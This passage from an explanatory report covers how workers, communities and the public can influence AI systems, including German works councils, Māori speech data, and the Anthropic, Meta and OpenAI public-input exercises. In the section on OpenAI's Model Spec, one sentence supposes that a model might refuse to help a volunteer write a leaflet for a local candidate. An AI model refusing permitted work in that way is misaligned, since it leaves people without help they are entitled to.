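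When an employer and works council can't agree on a matter that requires co-determination, a conciliation committee decides, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. The council can stop the employer from acting alone, but the committee can still approve the system over the council's objection or set conditions that neither side wanted. The phrase "a veto, not just a voice" in CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide from an employer-side group, therefore somewhat overstates the council's power.

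Employers can't safely ignore these rights. Covington warns that a court may suspend an AI system already in use until the employer completes the process. A court may also decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on a system introduced without the required consent. Employees can set up a works council after a monitoring system is in place and then claim rights over it.

The power also lasts beyond the original project. Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice, but the agreement's rules on matters that the conciliation committee could decide stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. An employer therefore can't escape limits on monitoring just by cancelling the agreement.

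Some of the council's concerns fall outside these rights. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025), a note on a case before a regional labour court in Hesse, says that a council can't force an agreement on data protection as such. A council worried about where employees' data goes would need to show that the system also monitors employees or affects another matter on the list.

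### When the law only requires notice

The European Union's AI Act has a weaker rule. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected employees before using a high-risk AI system at work. Covington notes that a breach can lead to a fine. But this rule doesn't prevent an employer that has given notice from using the system, even if the representatives object.

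Notice is much more useful to people who can act on it. The law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act leaves national rules on informing and consulting workers in place. A German works council that learns about a monitoring system can go to court or start conciliation, while representatives with no rights beyond notice can complain or try to organise a strike.

The AI Act is vaguer still about people outside the workplace. Maas and Moreno Inglés quote its preamble, under which developers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" and organisations using high-risk systems could do so "where appropriate", so the company decides whether anyone takes part. Maas and Moreno Inglés propose that the law require an independent person or body trained in stakeholder inclusion to join each design process, suggest who should take part and check what the developers did with stakeholders'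 input. Stakeholders could contest the developers' account of how they used it.

That would reduce the owner's control over who participates, but it would not give participants a veto. Its strength would depend on what happened after someone contested an account. If the independent body could only publish its disagreement, the developers could proceed anyway.

The same applies to public bodies that review a city's surveillance or AI purchases. Such a body decides if the contract is void without its approval, but only advises if the agency can sign despite its objections, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did on Smart Check. A body can also have an intermediate power, where the agency must wait for its review but can then reject its advice. The wait can give journalists and elected politicians time to examine the purchase.

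Exceptions, such as the one for urgent circumstances in Oakland's police surveillance law, can undo a binding rule. If the police decide what counts as urgent, they can use the technology first and justify it later. A stricter law would end any emergency use after a fixed number of days unless the reviewing body extended it.

### How German companies use these rights

Formal rights to take part in decisions can go unused. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) conducted a 2025 survey of 440 German companies with works councils and interviewed council members at 233 of them. Of these councils, 53% took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use and only 35% in planning it. Employers make the main design decisions during planning, so the councils are least involved at the stage where they could change the most.

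About half the councils reported no involvement in planning, introducing or overseeing technology, and levels of involvement had not changed significantly since 2024. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe workplaces where councils repeatedly have to fight for even their guaranteed rights.

However, formal agreements are becoming more common. Four companies had a specific agreement on AI in the 2024 survey, and 31 had one in 2025. The two surveys covered different sets of companies, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among companies surveyed in both years. Most companies still have no such agreement.

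Works councils still often lack knowledge about AI. In 2025, 37% of council members at companies using AI said that management gave them enough information to understand it, up from 25% a year earlier. The Works Constitution Act treats outside advice as necessary when a council has to assess AI, and the employer has to pay for that advice. Only 17% of councils had used this right. More than a quarter reported disputes with management over what counts as AI, perhaps partly because the label determines who pays for the expert.

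The survey didn't measure whether works councils changed any AI system. Many companies had dropped AI after a pilot, including 21 that had tried it in human resources and 40 that had tried it in IT. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that companies had often expected too much of the technology, so these cases can't count as refusals by works councils.

Deutsche Telekom is a better-documented case of influence. Haipeter et al. (2024) report that the group-wide works council helped to produce an AI manifesto, a digital roadmap and a new, more flexible type of IT agreement. They think this had rather important effects on how the company introduced AI. Still, these are rules for future systems. To show that the rules work, the company or the council would need to name a system that Telekom changed or abandoned because of them.

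The employers' guide from the CHRO Association recommends agreements that cover categories of AI use instead of named products, because companies replace products quickly. This can suit workers too, since a limit on performance monitoring would carry over to the next product. But a broad category can also cover a new tool that the council never reviewed and would have rejected. An agreement could avoid this by listing the changes that reopen negotiations, such as new data about individuals or a new use in dismissals.

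### A needed resource: Māori speech recordings

People can also gain power by holding something that developers need. Birhane and colleagues describe a Māori community that held the recordings a company would need to build Māori speech recognition. The community could therefore refuse to hand them over and set the terms for their use.

Here the community decides who may use the data and for what. It doesn't need a seat on any company's panel, because a company that wants the recordings has to ask the community for them. To keep this control, the community had to record and annotate the speech, and it presumably gave up whatever the companies would have paid.

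Arrangements that give affected people the power to decide leave evidence that outsiders can inspect. *Voices in the Loop* lists licensing terms, consent policies, rules for removing sensitive material and committees that approve access to data. It notes that Indigenous language projects may put community authority over licensing at the centre of participation. A committee that must approve every request for data can veto each new use, a power that workshop participants almost never get.

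This power depends on the data being scarce. There is so much English text and speech that no group of English speakers could delay a language model by withholding theirs. Even for a small language, a company might collect other recordings from broadcasts or the internet, or pay people to make new ones. A licence also binds only those who accept it, and a community that suspects a breach needs evidence and probably a lawyer to enforce it.

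The owner of a tool can easily get around this kind of leverage, as the city's benefit tool shows. Suppose a tenants' association had collected records of who lost their home, with families' consent. The city might need those records to train a model that predicts eviction, so the association could insist that nobody use the model to refuse help. But the city could go back to predicting who qualifies, using its own records. The association would then lose its leverage, and the families would get a worse tool.

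### Ownership: communities that build their own

A group that owns the whole project doesn't need an outside owner's consent. Masakhane, the African-language translation community, comes close to this. *Participatory AI* credits its work with translation systems for over 30 languages and reports that people without formal training made scientific contributions. Masakhane shows that participation can work beyond small, local projects.

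Masakhane's members changed which languages the technology covers, which is more than most participants in the other projects could do. They have less control over how the results are used, because companies could still build products with them. The Māori community withheld its recordings, so it can refuse a user. A group that publishes benchmarks helps other researchers working on its languages but gives up some of that control. Both choices are reasonable, but they involve different kinds of ownership.

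Costs limit how much a community can own. *Participatory AI* concludes that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers to taking part in training the largest models, some of which cost more than a billion dollars. It therefore focuses on systems adapted from those models for a particular use. A community that adapts a model can own its data and the adapted version but still depend on the company that made the original. The business-planning tool in Pittsburgh became dependent in this way when its developers gave up hosting open models themselves.

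Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation can't fix this without changes in who owns the underlying resources, especially computing power. They cite a report that deals by large technology companies made up two-thirds of the $27 billion young AI companies raised in 2023. They discuss several alternatives. In platform cooperatives, workers or other stakeholders own the service. The political theorist James Muldoon proposes that people manage digital assets at the smallest workable level, whether local, regional, national or global. Some organisations use blockchains to run votes among their members.

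These are mostly proposals, and Maas and Moreno Inglés acknowledge that there is no clear roadmap for Muldoon's. The idea of using the smallest workable level is still helpful in practice. A tenants' association could plausibly own a tool that helps with applications. It couldn't own a chip factory, but it doesn't need one to decide which questions the tool includes.

### Who is left out?

Binding powers mostly go to people who are already organised, such as writers with a union or German employees with a works council. Where there is no works council, the Works Constitution Act requires employers to inform individuals about changes to their jobs, but to consult employees only about measures that might affect health and safety. The survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack excluded workplaces with no council or fewer than 50 employees, so even its mixed results come from the better-organised part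 of the economy.

One reply is to set rules that apply across companies. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* ("Discussing tomorrow's solutions today"), argues that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI for their colleagues, but that such standards will be essential. Klengel directs an institute at a foundation linked to the German unions, so this isn't a neutral view. But Klengel is right that works councils leave a gap, and a general limit on monitoring would protect a warehouse worker who has never met a union representative.

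That still does not help benefit applicants, whose interests can conflict with those of organised staff. Caseworkers might refuse, for good reasons, software that records their individual decisions. But those records could show that some caseworkers treat certain applicants unfairly, as Amsterdam's did when they wrongly flagged women more often. If only caseworkers have a veto, applicants could lose that check, so they need their own rights over the decisions that affect them.

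Even when people are organised, their representatives may not share their priorities. Under the Writers Guild's health deal, a writer will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for coverage from July 2027, up from $46,759 in July 2025. A well-paid writer worried about AI might have ranked the Guild's demands differently from a struggling writer about to lose health insurance.

Members can hold their representatives to account. The Guild's members had to ratify its deal after the negotiators approved it. In Germany, any employee can propose a topic to the works council, and the council must put it on the agenda within two months if 5% of employees support it. Councils could also talk to employees more. In 2025, 45% said they had done so about AI as part of a specific software project. They must not disclose trade secrets that the employer has marked as confidential, which can make it hard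 to explain to colleagues what they are negotiating.

### Do vetoes stop useful systems?

Employers' main complaint is delay. Works councils often seek a say over data protection when a company introduces new IT, which can cause significant delays and high costs, according to the Simmons & Simmons note. In September 2026, German employers called for faster procedures and limits on works councils' involvement in certain cases, so that companies could act more freely in a crisis or reorganisation (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). The metalworkers' union replied that councils protect employees' health and rights and need more power (Rhein-Zeitung, *IG Metall*, 2026).

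The complaint has some merit. When a good tool arrives a year late, people lose a year of its benefits, and a council could use its right to approve monitoring to bargain for something unrelated. But the rights have not kept AI out of German workplaces. Every company in the survey by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack had a works council, and 62% of them used at least one AI application in regular operation in 2025, up from 50% the year before. The survey can't show whether some would have adopted more without a council.

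Involving the council may also benefit the employer. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that employees accepted AI more readily where the council was involved. Involvement may build acceptance, or companies with good labour relations may tend to have both. The employers' guide still advises bringing councils in early, which suggests that some employers consider it worthwhile.

People sometimes need a delay, as they did with Smart Check in Amsterdam. A conciliation procedure limits the damage from a mistaken objection, because someone else can approve the system after hearing both sides. The city could add a deadline so that a panel can't block a tool by failing to meet.

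Germany's parliament can weaken works councils' rights, although an individual employer cannot, and the law may soon change. Covington reports that the governing coalition wants to help employers introduce AI more easily and quickly while respecting co-determination, and that it expects employers and unions to develop proposals. By December 2026 the two sides had agreed on a joint position about AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026)).

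### Power without the burden

Ownership, by contrast, can leave people with few resources doing the work and taking the blame. A tenants' association that runs its own tool has to maintain it, protect applicants' data and answer for its mistakes. The city might gladly hand over these duties, especially if it also cuts the staff who used to do them.

People can have binding power over a system without running it. A German works council, for example, can refuse a monitoring system without having to build a better one. German law makes the employer pay for the council's AI expert and holds the employer legally responsible, as the data controller, for personal data that the council processes in its work.

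The city could set up its tenants' panel the same way. Any change to the threshold would need the panel's approval, and a neutral committee would settle deadlocks by a fixed date. The city would pay for an independent adviser and remain legally responsible for the tool. Panel members would still have to read the papers and spend their evenings in meetings, so the city should pay them too.

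## Can the public influence general-purpose AI models?

A tenants' panel can hold a veto over the benefit tool's urgency threshold because the city sets the threshold. If the city instead built the tool on a general-purpose model (a large model that one company trains and many organisations adapt to their own uses), the panel could still approve the instructions that the city gives the model. But much of the tool's behaviour would come from training that the company finished before the city signed a contract, without any input from the tenants.

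The questions in the 2023 grid are much harder to answer for a general-purpose model. The developer can't say precisely what participation is for, because people will use the same model to write software, plan holidays and sort benefit claims. The model affects nearly everyone, so no group has an obvious claim to take part, and benefit applicants compete with many other groups for one company's attention. The developer also chooses the training data and the model's size early on, and outsiders often don't learn what the data contains.

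Suresh and colleagues point out that even routine checks are harder with general-purpose models. Someone who knows how caseworkers fill in forms can search benefit records for misleading entries. It is much less clear what to look for in text from all over the internet when the model could be used for anything.

### What outsiders contribute now

Suresh and colleagues used the grid to sort the ways people outside the development team contribute to general-purpose models. One of the main ways is rating answers. Contract workers pick the better of two answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers use those predictions as a reward in further training. The researchers place rating at "consult" on all four questions because raters can only apply the developers' standards to a model that already exists.

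In red teaming, outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. They sometimes discuss their findings with the developers, which counts as "include", but the company decides which faults to fix. Other projects ask people in one field about the risks that matter to them. In maternal health, for example, healthcare workers and people who had given birth helped write principles for using language models. UbuntuAI, an exploratory project, goes further than most by proposing that African artists build a shared dataset of their work and license it for payment.

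Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much power public participation can give people, partly because companies have little reason to share it. They answer to shareholders, and large technology firms maintain that they aren't liable for what others do with their products. Working with an advocacy group can also expose a company to public criticism or to regulators. Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners in commercial AI labs in 2023 and found similar obstacles, including incentives that favoured other work and a lack of resources.

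The other cause is that these models are general, and would be even if a university or a government trained them. People know most about their own circumstances, but a general model needs rules that apply everywhere. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a high-school teacher. She could say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but a company may ask her whether a language model should prioritize "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions".

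### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had 1,000 American adults vote on rules for a chatbot in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of written principles. The organisers wrote the opening statements and decided how to turn the votes into a public constitution.

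Suresh and colleagues report that Anthropic's developers removed the more controversial principles, such as whether the model should put individual or collective good first. This makes the list easier to defend, but it leaves the hard cases to the company. If 90% of voters wanted the model to be respectful and 55% wanted it to put individual freedom first, only the first principle would become a rule. Users will still ask questions in which freedom and the common good conflict, and the model's answers will depend on the rest of its training, which the voters had no part in.

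Anthropic trained one research model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. This comparison with what the developers would have done alone is better evidence of an effect than most participatory projects have.

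Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution as Claude's, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its guidance. Outside experts and earlier Claude models commented on that document, but expert comments don't give the public the influence a vote would.

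### Meta's community forums

Meta has consulted the public through discussion instead of a vote on a list of rules. In 2023, it and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups online, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Meta chose the subject, which was how AI chatbots should behave.

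Most participants in each country accepted chatbots that seem human, and chatbots that remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. These conditions are more useful to a developer than a yes or no, and participants had time to hear objections. But Meta was free to ignore the results. The results also didn't conflict much with what a chatbot company would want to do anyway, so a later product that remembers conversations would be poor evidence that the forum had influenced it.

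### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has done more to connect public input to its Model Spec, the published rules describing how it wants its models to behave. In 2023 it funded outside teams to develop ways of gathering "democratic inputs", including online votes, chat-room discussions and focus groups. Suresh and colleagues say many of these projects produced statements of what people wanted without explaining how a developer should use them. By February 2025 OpenAI was running its own pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

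OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the results of a study with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. They didn't review the Spec itself. The study had four steps:

1. OpenAI's researchers chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and generated four answers to each.
2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.
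3. A language model, the "Model Spec Ranker", ranked the same answers according to the Spec.
4. Where the two rankings differed most, a researcher or another model proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt.

On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

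The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly because of that training rather than the Spec's content.

The results slightly weaken the argument from generality, because people in many countries can apparently judge, without a particular classroom or clinic in mind, whether a chatbot should admit that it doesn't know something. The argument is stronger on politics and sex, where the gaps appeared and where norms vary between places.

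### What OpenAI adopted and what it turned down

OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the old and new wording. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new version allows such content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign.

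This was a clarification, OpenAI's term for cases where participants want something that the Spec's principles already support but its wording leaves unclear. By that definition, the public improved the wording of a sentence without changing the policy. The change still matters, because a model might otherwise have refused to help a volunteer write a leaflet for a local candidate.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI did not adopt two more ambitious requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content for specific audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk that someone would target individuals on a huge scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually but said it needed more research and product work first, so the public changed neither the aim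 nor the timing.

OpenAI's refusal on political content is probably the best argument for letting the company keep the final say. Participants saw one prompt at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless. The danger comes from sending millions of them, which participants couldn't see in the exercise. But OpenAI designed the exercise that way. A citizens' jury could have heard from an expert on election manipulation before voting, and it might well have reached the same decision as OpenAI.

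Turning people's answers into the final wording also took a good deal of interpretation. A researcher who read participants' comments noticed that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But a researcher couldn't read every comment if there were many more participants. OpenAI didn't show participants the proposed changes, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. OpenAI also lists the limited legitimacy of a heavily automated process among the study's weaknesses.

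A change to the Spec doesn't immediately change a product, because developers must first train models to follow it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o followed the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI has since released newer models. The tests also cover the whole Spec, so the results can't show whether the public's changes took effect.

### The October 2026 revision

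OpenAI's staff write the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says public feedback, including comments through its feedback forms, has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. It describes collective alignment as one way it gathers such feedback.

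On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the changes without tracing any of them to public input. OpenAI says it will keep learning from feedback, among other things. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version. The public could therefore comment on the new structure only after OpenAI had chosen it.

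People might have wanted to discuss some of the changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found that OpenAI had cut back guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks loving humanity is more than a matter of style. A blogger with time to compare two long documents can object publicly, but OpenAI doesn't have to respond.

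Mowshowitz also found that the order of authority hadn't fundamentally changed. OpenAI sets the Spec's highest-level rules, and developers and users can give instructions within them. No public body has a place in that order. None of the exercises at Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI gave an outside body a binding vote.

Outsiders can at least track changes to the wording. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links to a dated copy of the Spec, so a reader could compare the sentence on political content across versions. To establish that the public had influence, OpenAI would also have to publish which changes came from the public and what its staff had planned before the consultation.

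### Is broad input enough?

Developers can reasonably argue that their exercises reach people other methods miss. A citizens' jury usually involves a few dozen people from one place, while OpenAI heard from people in 19 countries. It used the results to edit rules that apply to all its models. A small change to a model's default behavior can affect more people than a veto over one city's tool. Company staff can also revise the rules quickly as models gain new abilities, which would be difficult if every revision needed a new assembly.

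Critics reply that the questions are too narrow because they leave out whether to develop the model, what else to train it on and where people may use it. Bachmann and colleagues, who want to open such decisions to a vote, note that a small number of people still make most of them.

Both sides have a point because they are measuring different things. The exercises have gathered views from many people and changed some wording, but the company still makes every decision. The developers' argument about speed is weaker for choices companies make long before a release, such as which kinds of data to collect, because there is more time to consult people about those than about an urgent safety fix.

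The critics' demand for a vote on whether to build a model is harder to meet for a general-purpose model than for the city's benefit tool. Tenants can weigh the benefit tool against hiring more caseworkers. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible benefits and harms, which fall on different people. Even after a "no" vote, a company in another country could build a similar model. Governments could still set conditions for all developers, which one company's survey can't do.

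A company could share some power without waiting for such laws. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults that a user or developer can override, though OpenAI describes defaults as powerful. OpenAI could let a randomly chosen panel hear from experts and then decide a few defaults, promising in advance to adopt the result unless it breaks a safety rule. A mistake would do limited damage because anyone who disliked the default could change it. Defaults are also the easiest place to start, because OpenAI says public proposals are less likely to succeed when they concern rules with higher authority.

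### A layer for each field

Suresh and colleagues think more participation should happen closer to where people use a model. They compare a general-purpose model to the foundation of a building. They want a "subfloor" on top of it, made up of shared data, tests, rules and institutions for one field, such as journalism or healthcare. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place. Non-profits, unions, local governments or community groups would own most subfloors, so a company couldn't simply stop listening to them.

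Their journalism example starts with newspapers and writers who object that companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. A local newspaper can do little about this alone. A lawsuit is expensive, and the developer would hardly notice if one small paper withdrew its articles. But a union such as the NewsGuild, which represents media workers, could organise many newsrooms:

1. Publishers and writers put their articles into a shared dataset with a common licence, and add new work as they publish it.
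2. Together they demand that developers remove or filter their work from existing training data.
3. They negotiate a lasting agreement that sets a price for any further use.
4. The dataset can also let writers choose whether a model may consult their work when it answers a question. If the articles stay in a separate store and out of the training data, a writer can withdraw them later.

Each newsroom would still decide whether to use an AI tool. A small paper considering a tool for drafting headlines could rely on the shared licence and spend its time on questions about its own readers and staff.

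The same structure could work for housing benefit, as the last column of this table shows.

| Layer | Journalism | Housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A company trains a general-purpose model | The city uses the same model |
| Subfloor | A union licenses articles and negotiates payment | Tenants' groups from several cities write shared tests, such as whether a model misreads letters about rent arrears |
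| Surface | A newsroom decides whether to use a headline tool | The city's panel decides whether and how the city uses the model |

The shared tests would save each city's panel from rediscovering the same faults. In healthcare, Suresh and colleagues suggest something similar for software that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. Because no single clinic would have enough recordings of the rarer dialects, patient groups would pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve and test a shared model. Each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use it.

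The proposal is promising but untested. Suresh and colleagues discussed each case with an expert in the field, but the cases are hypothetical. The nearest real example is probably the Hollywood writers' contract, in which even a strong union won only the right to hear about training licences and request a discussion, not the right to block them. A subfloor in journalism would also have to settle conflicts among its own members. Newspapers often claim the copyright in their reporters' articles, so a licence could bring money to publishers while the reporters lose work to the model.

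Tenants' groups have less to bargain with, because a developer doesn't need their data. They would have to rely on the cities that buy the model for bargaining power. If twenty cities agreed not to buy any model that failed the shared tests, a developer would have a reason to fix the faults. One city acting alone would probably have to accept the model as it is.

Suresh and colleagues recognise that more layers can make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. If the tool ranks an urgent case last, the developer can blame the city's instructions, the city can point out that the model passed the shared tests, and the groups that wrote the tests can say they never approved the city's use. Contracts would need to assign that responsibility in advance. A subfloor can also grow too large. One meant to represent all English speakers would be almost as remote from a tenant as the company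 is.

Testing would also burden groups that already have little time or money. Cities could pay for the tests from what they spend on the software, since they would otherwise have to do much of the checking themselves. Applicants would then have a real say over whether their city uses the model and some influence over which faults the developer fixes, but none over whether the developer trains its next model.

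## In what order should the choices be made?

Tenants can have a say over whether their city uses an AI tool only if the city asks them before it signs the contract. Order therefore matters, both for the choices a project team makes about participation (its purpose, scope, participants and form) and for the tactics it uses, such as whether to run a survey before giving anyone a vote. The order of the choices doesn't determine the order of the tactics, because a team that starts by defining the purpose of participation could still open with either a survey or a veto.

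### The case for starting with purpose

The argument for choosing the purpose first, then the scope, the people and the form, is that each choice narrows the next. Suppose the city also owns housing and wants a tool that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. If the purpose is to stop dangerous faults from waiting too long, the main decision to open to stakeholders is what counts as urgent. The people who know most about that are tenants who have lived with a dangerous fault and the repair staff who eventually saw it. If many of those tenants are elderly and don't use the internet, an online form won't reach them, so the city will have to phone or visit.

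The reverse order tends to go wrong. A team that starts by booking a two-hour evening workshop will get the tenants who are free that evening, and they can discuss only what fits into that time. Starting with the people causes trouble too. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that their team had started with the people it could easily contact, and admitted that it had left out the people the project was meant to benefit.

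In their 2021 paper, Delgado and colleagues called the choices "sequential decisions". Their 2023 paper presents the choices as questions to ask "throughout the lifecycle" of a participatory project, and adds that participants and policymakers can ask them too. Neither paper compares projects that made the choices in different orders, so the case for a fixed order is untested.

The later wording is easier to defend because a later answer can also change an earlier one. Tenants might tell the city that urgent requests already reach the top of the queue, and that the real problem is contractors who mark unfinished jobs as finished. A ranking tool wouldn't fix that, so involving tenants would have changed the project's purpose. It still makes sense to start with purpose, as long as the team is willing to revisit it.

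### Who makes the first choice?

The main objection to this order is that whoever sets the purpose has already decided a lot. If the housing department announces that it wants to "rank requests more accurately", a tenant's request for more plumbers is outside the scope before the first meeting. Critics therefore want stakeholders to agree on the process first, including why they are meeting, what they can change and who else should be there. None of the 80 projects in the 2023 survey did this.

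Some practitioners recommend designing the process together with stakeholders. Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* (2026) summarises a talk by Henrietta Hopkins, who directs a research agency specialising in deliberation. Hopkins named designing the process together as a key theme of three British projects, including one on digital identity and one on biometrics. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) suggests convening an advisory panel of insiders and outsiders even before the purpose is clear, so that they can help define it.

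Someone still has to choose the people who agree on the process. If the department picks three friendly tenants, it keeps control and can cite their agreement to justify its decisions. No procedure can entirely remove this initial choice, but the city can limit it and make it easier to undo. It could ask the tenants' association to name half of a small planning group, draw the rest by lot, and let the group change the purpose and add members.

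Participants who join very early also have little to react to. In 2023 and 2024, ECNL tested its framework with Discord on models that detect abusive content. ECNL reports that joining at the ideas stage let it influence several product areas, but there was less concrete information to share and less clear direction. ECNL was testing its own framework, so its favourable account isn't independent.

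In practice, project owners make most of these choices. Delgado and colleagues found that owners had "unparalleled authority" over how people took part, even when they meant to empower participants. But interviewees also described constraints on owners, including legal mandates, management targets and pressure over who took part. One in financial services was expected to add stakeholders for "business needs", and one in education had to include the project's sponsors. An academic had started a multi-year project hoping to find outside funding later. Without that funding, such a project can end early and leave its participants stranded.

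The twelve interviews suggest that many projects begin with a law, a deadline or a grant that leaves a few decisions open, and that the team then finds a purpose to fit. Twelve interviews can't show how common each constraint is. An honest team would start by writing down what is already fixed and who fixed it. Some of these limits are firmer than others. For example, a housing director can move a launch date they chose themselves, but can't ignore a statute.

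### Start light or share power first?

Most projects don't need to order their tactics because they use only one. Delgado and colleagues surveyed 80 projects and found only 18 whose teams described involving the same participants more than once.

The argument for starting with a survey or a short meeting is that few tenants will give up several evenings to discuss software they have never heard of with a landlord they don't trust. These first steps take little time and show the city what people already know and who is missing. GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for public agencies, gives two examples from American cities. Long Beach surveyed residents about AI and used the 280 responses to plan five workshops. Portland held introductory sessions in English and Spanish before asking residents how the city should use AI, and the residents'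 recommendations informed its internal policies on auditing AI.

These are success stories from a handbook that promotes engagement. They suggest that starting with light participation can improve the next session, but neither account describes residents later gaining a vote.

The case for sharing power first is that the biggest decisions come early. If the city spends six months on surveys and signs a contract in the meantime, a later panel may have only the screens left to discuss. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, warns that user research often happens too late for substantive changes. Partnership on AI also describes "participation fatigue", which can come from repeatedly giving up time or having to retell painful experiences. Tenants who have sat through three consultations that changed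 nothing may well skip the fourth, even if it gives them a vote.

Trust doesn't have to come first either. Partnership on AI points out that people who distrust an organisation can still have a productive discussion with it, as long as everyone stays involved. Distrustful tenants may be better served by a veto than a survey, because a veto doesn't depend on the city's goodwill.

A pilot in San José complicates both arguments. While testing AI that detects street hazards, the city consulted residents through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and group discussions. According to the GovAI Coalition, residents' privacy concerns led the city to drop homeless encampments and graffiti from the tests and concentrate on potholes and rubbish. These light tactics changed what the system was meant to detect, probably because the city used them during the first phase of the pilot. But the handbook mentions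 no rule that would stop the city from adding encampment detection later.

The two approaches are compatible if the owner decides early who has authority and uses the lighter tactics first. Before it sends out a survey, the city could promise in writing that the repair tool won't launch without tenants' approval. The survey and the workshops would then help tenants decide whether to approve the tool. Tenants would vote only after learning about it, which addresses a common worry about sharing power first, that people might block something they don't understand.

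Amsterdam's "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, offer modest support for deciding early how much influence participants will have. ECNL, which helped the city plan its consultation, reports that residents valued knowing how much influence they had. A citizen panel asked for lights and recognisable stickers on the bikes, and the city added them. This was a fairly small decision, though it made the bikes easier to notice, which matters to the people they photograph.

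### What the practical guides advise

Three organisations have turned this sort of advice into steps. Partnership on AI writes mainly for companies, and ECNL writes for anyone who designs AI products or services. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed its *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025) by working with staff at the UK Ministry of Justice.

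| Step | Partnership on AI | ECNL | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the purpose | Agree on a shared purpose | Describe the project, its likely effects and the groups affected |
| 2 | Understand incentives and risks | Discuss barriers and limits | Consider how the team's own backgrounds shape its view |
| 3 | Identify whom to involve | Decide when to involve people | Set objectives, including how much say people will have |
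| 4 | Work out what the organisation can do, including what participants can change | Decide whom to involve | Choose methods |
| 5 | Define the relationship with participants | Choose methods | |
| 6 | Assess the process | Show what changed, and evaluate | |

All three recommend that a team know why it is involving people, and which people, before it chooses a method. They also recommend settling how much influence participants will have, and none treats participation as a single event. The table of contents of The Alan Turing Institute's workbook *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) places "Revisiting Engagement Method" between the design-phase and deployment impact assessments.

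The guides support choosing the form last, but they disagree about the order of purpose, people and scope. Partnership on AI thinks the team is best placed to define the purpose, while ECNL wants affected people to help define it. In the Turing booklet, the team identifies affected groups before setting objectives for involving them, so people come before purpose. Partnership on AI's steps put people before scope, although its general advice is to define the scope before recruiting anyone.

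ECNL's approach seems better for a public landlord, because a purpose that only the landlord cares about will attract few tenants. Partnership on AI's approach is more realistic for a company that wants help with a narrow technical fault. None of the guides is evidence that its order works, though ECNL consulted more than 300 people and groups in writing its framework.

Guides' labels for methods can also mislead. The Turing booklet lists citizens' juries under "empower", its highest degree of participation, although most juries can only make recommendations.

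### A procedure with places to stop

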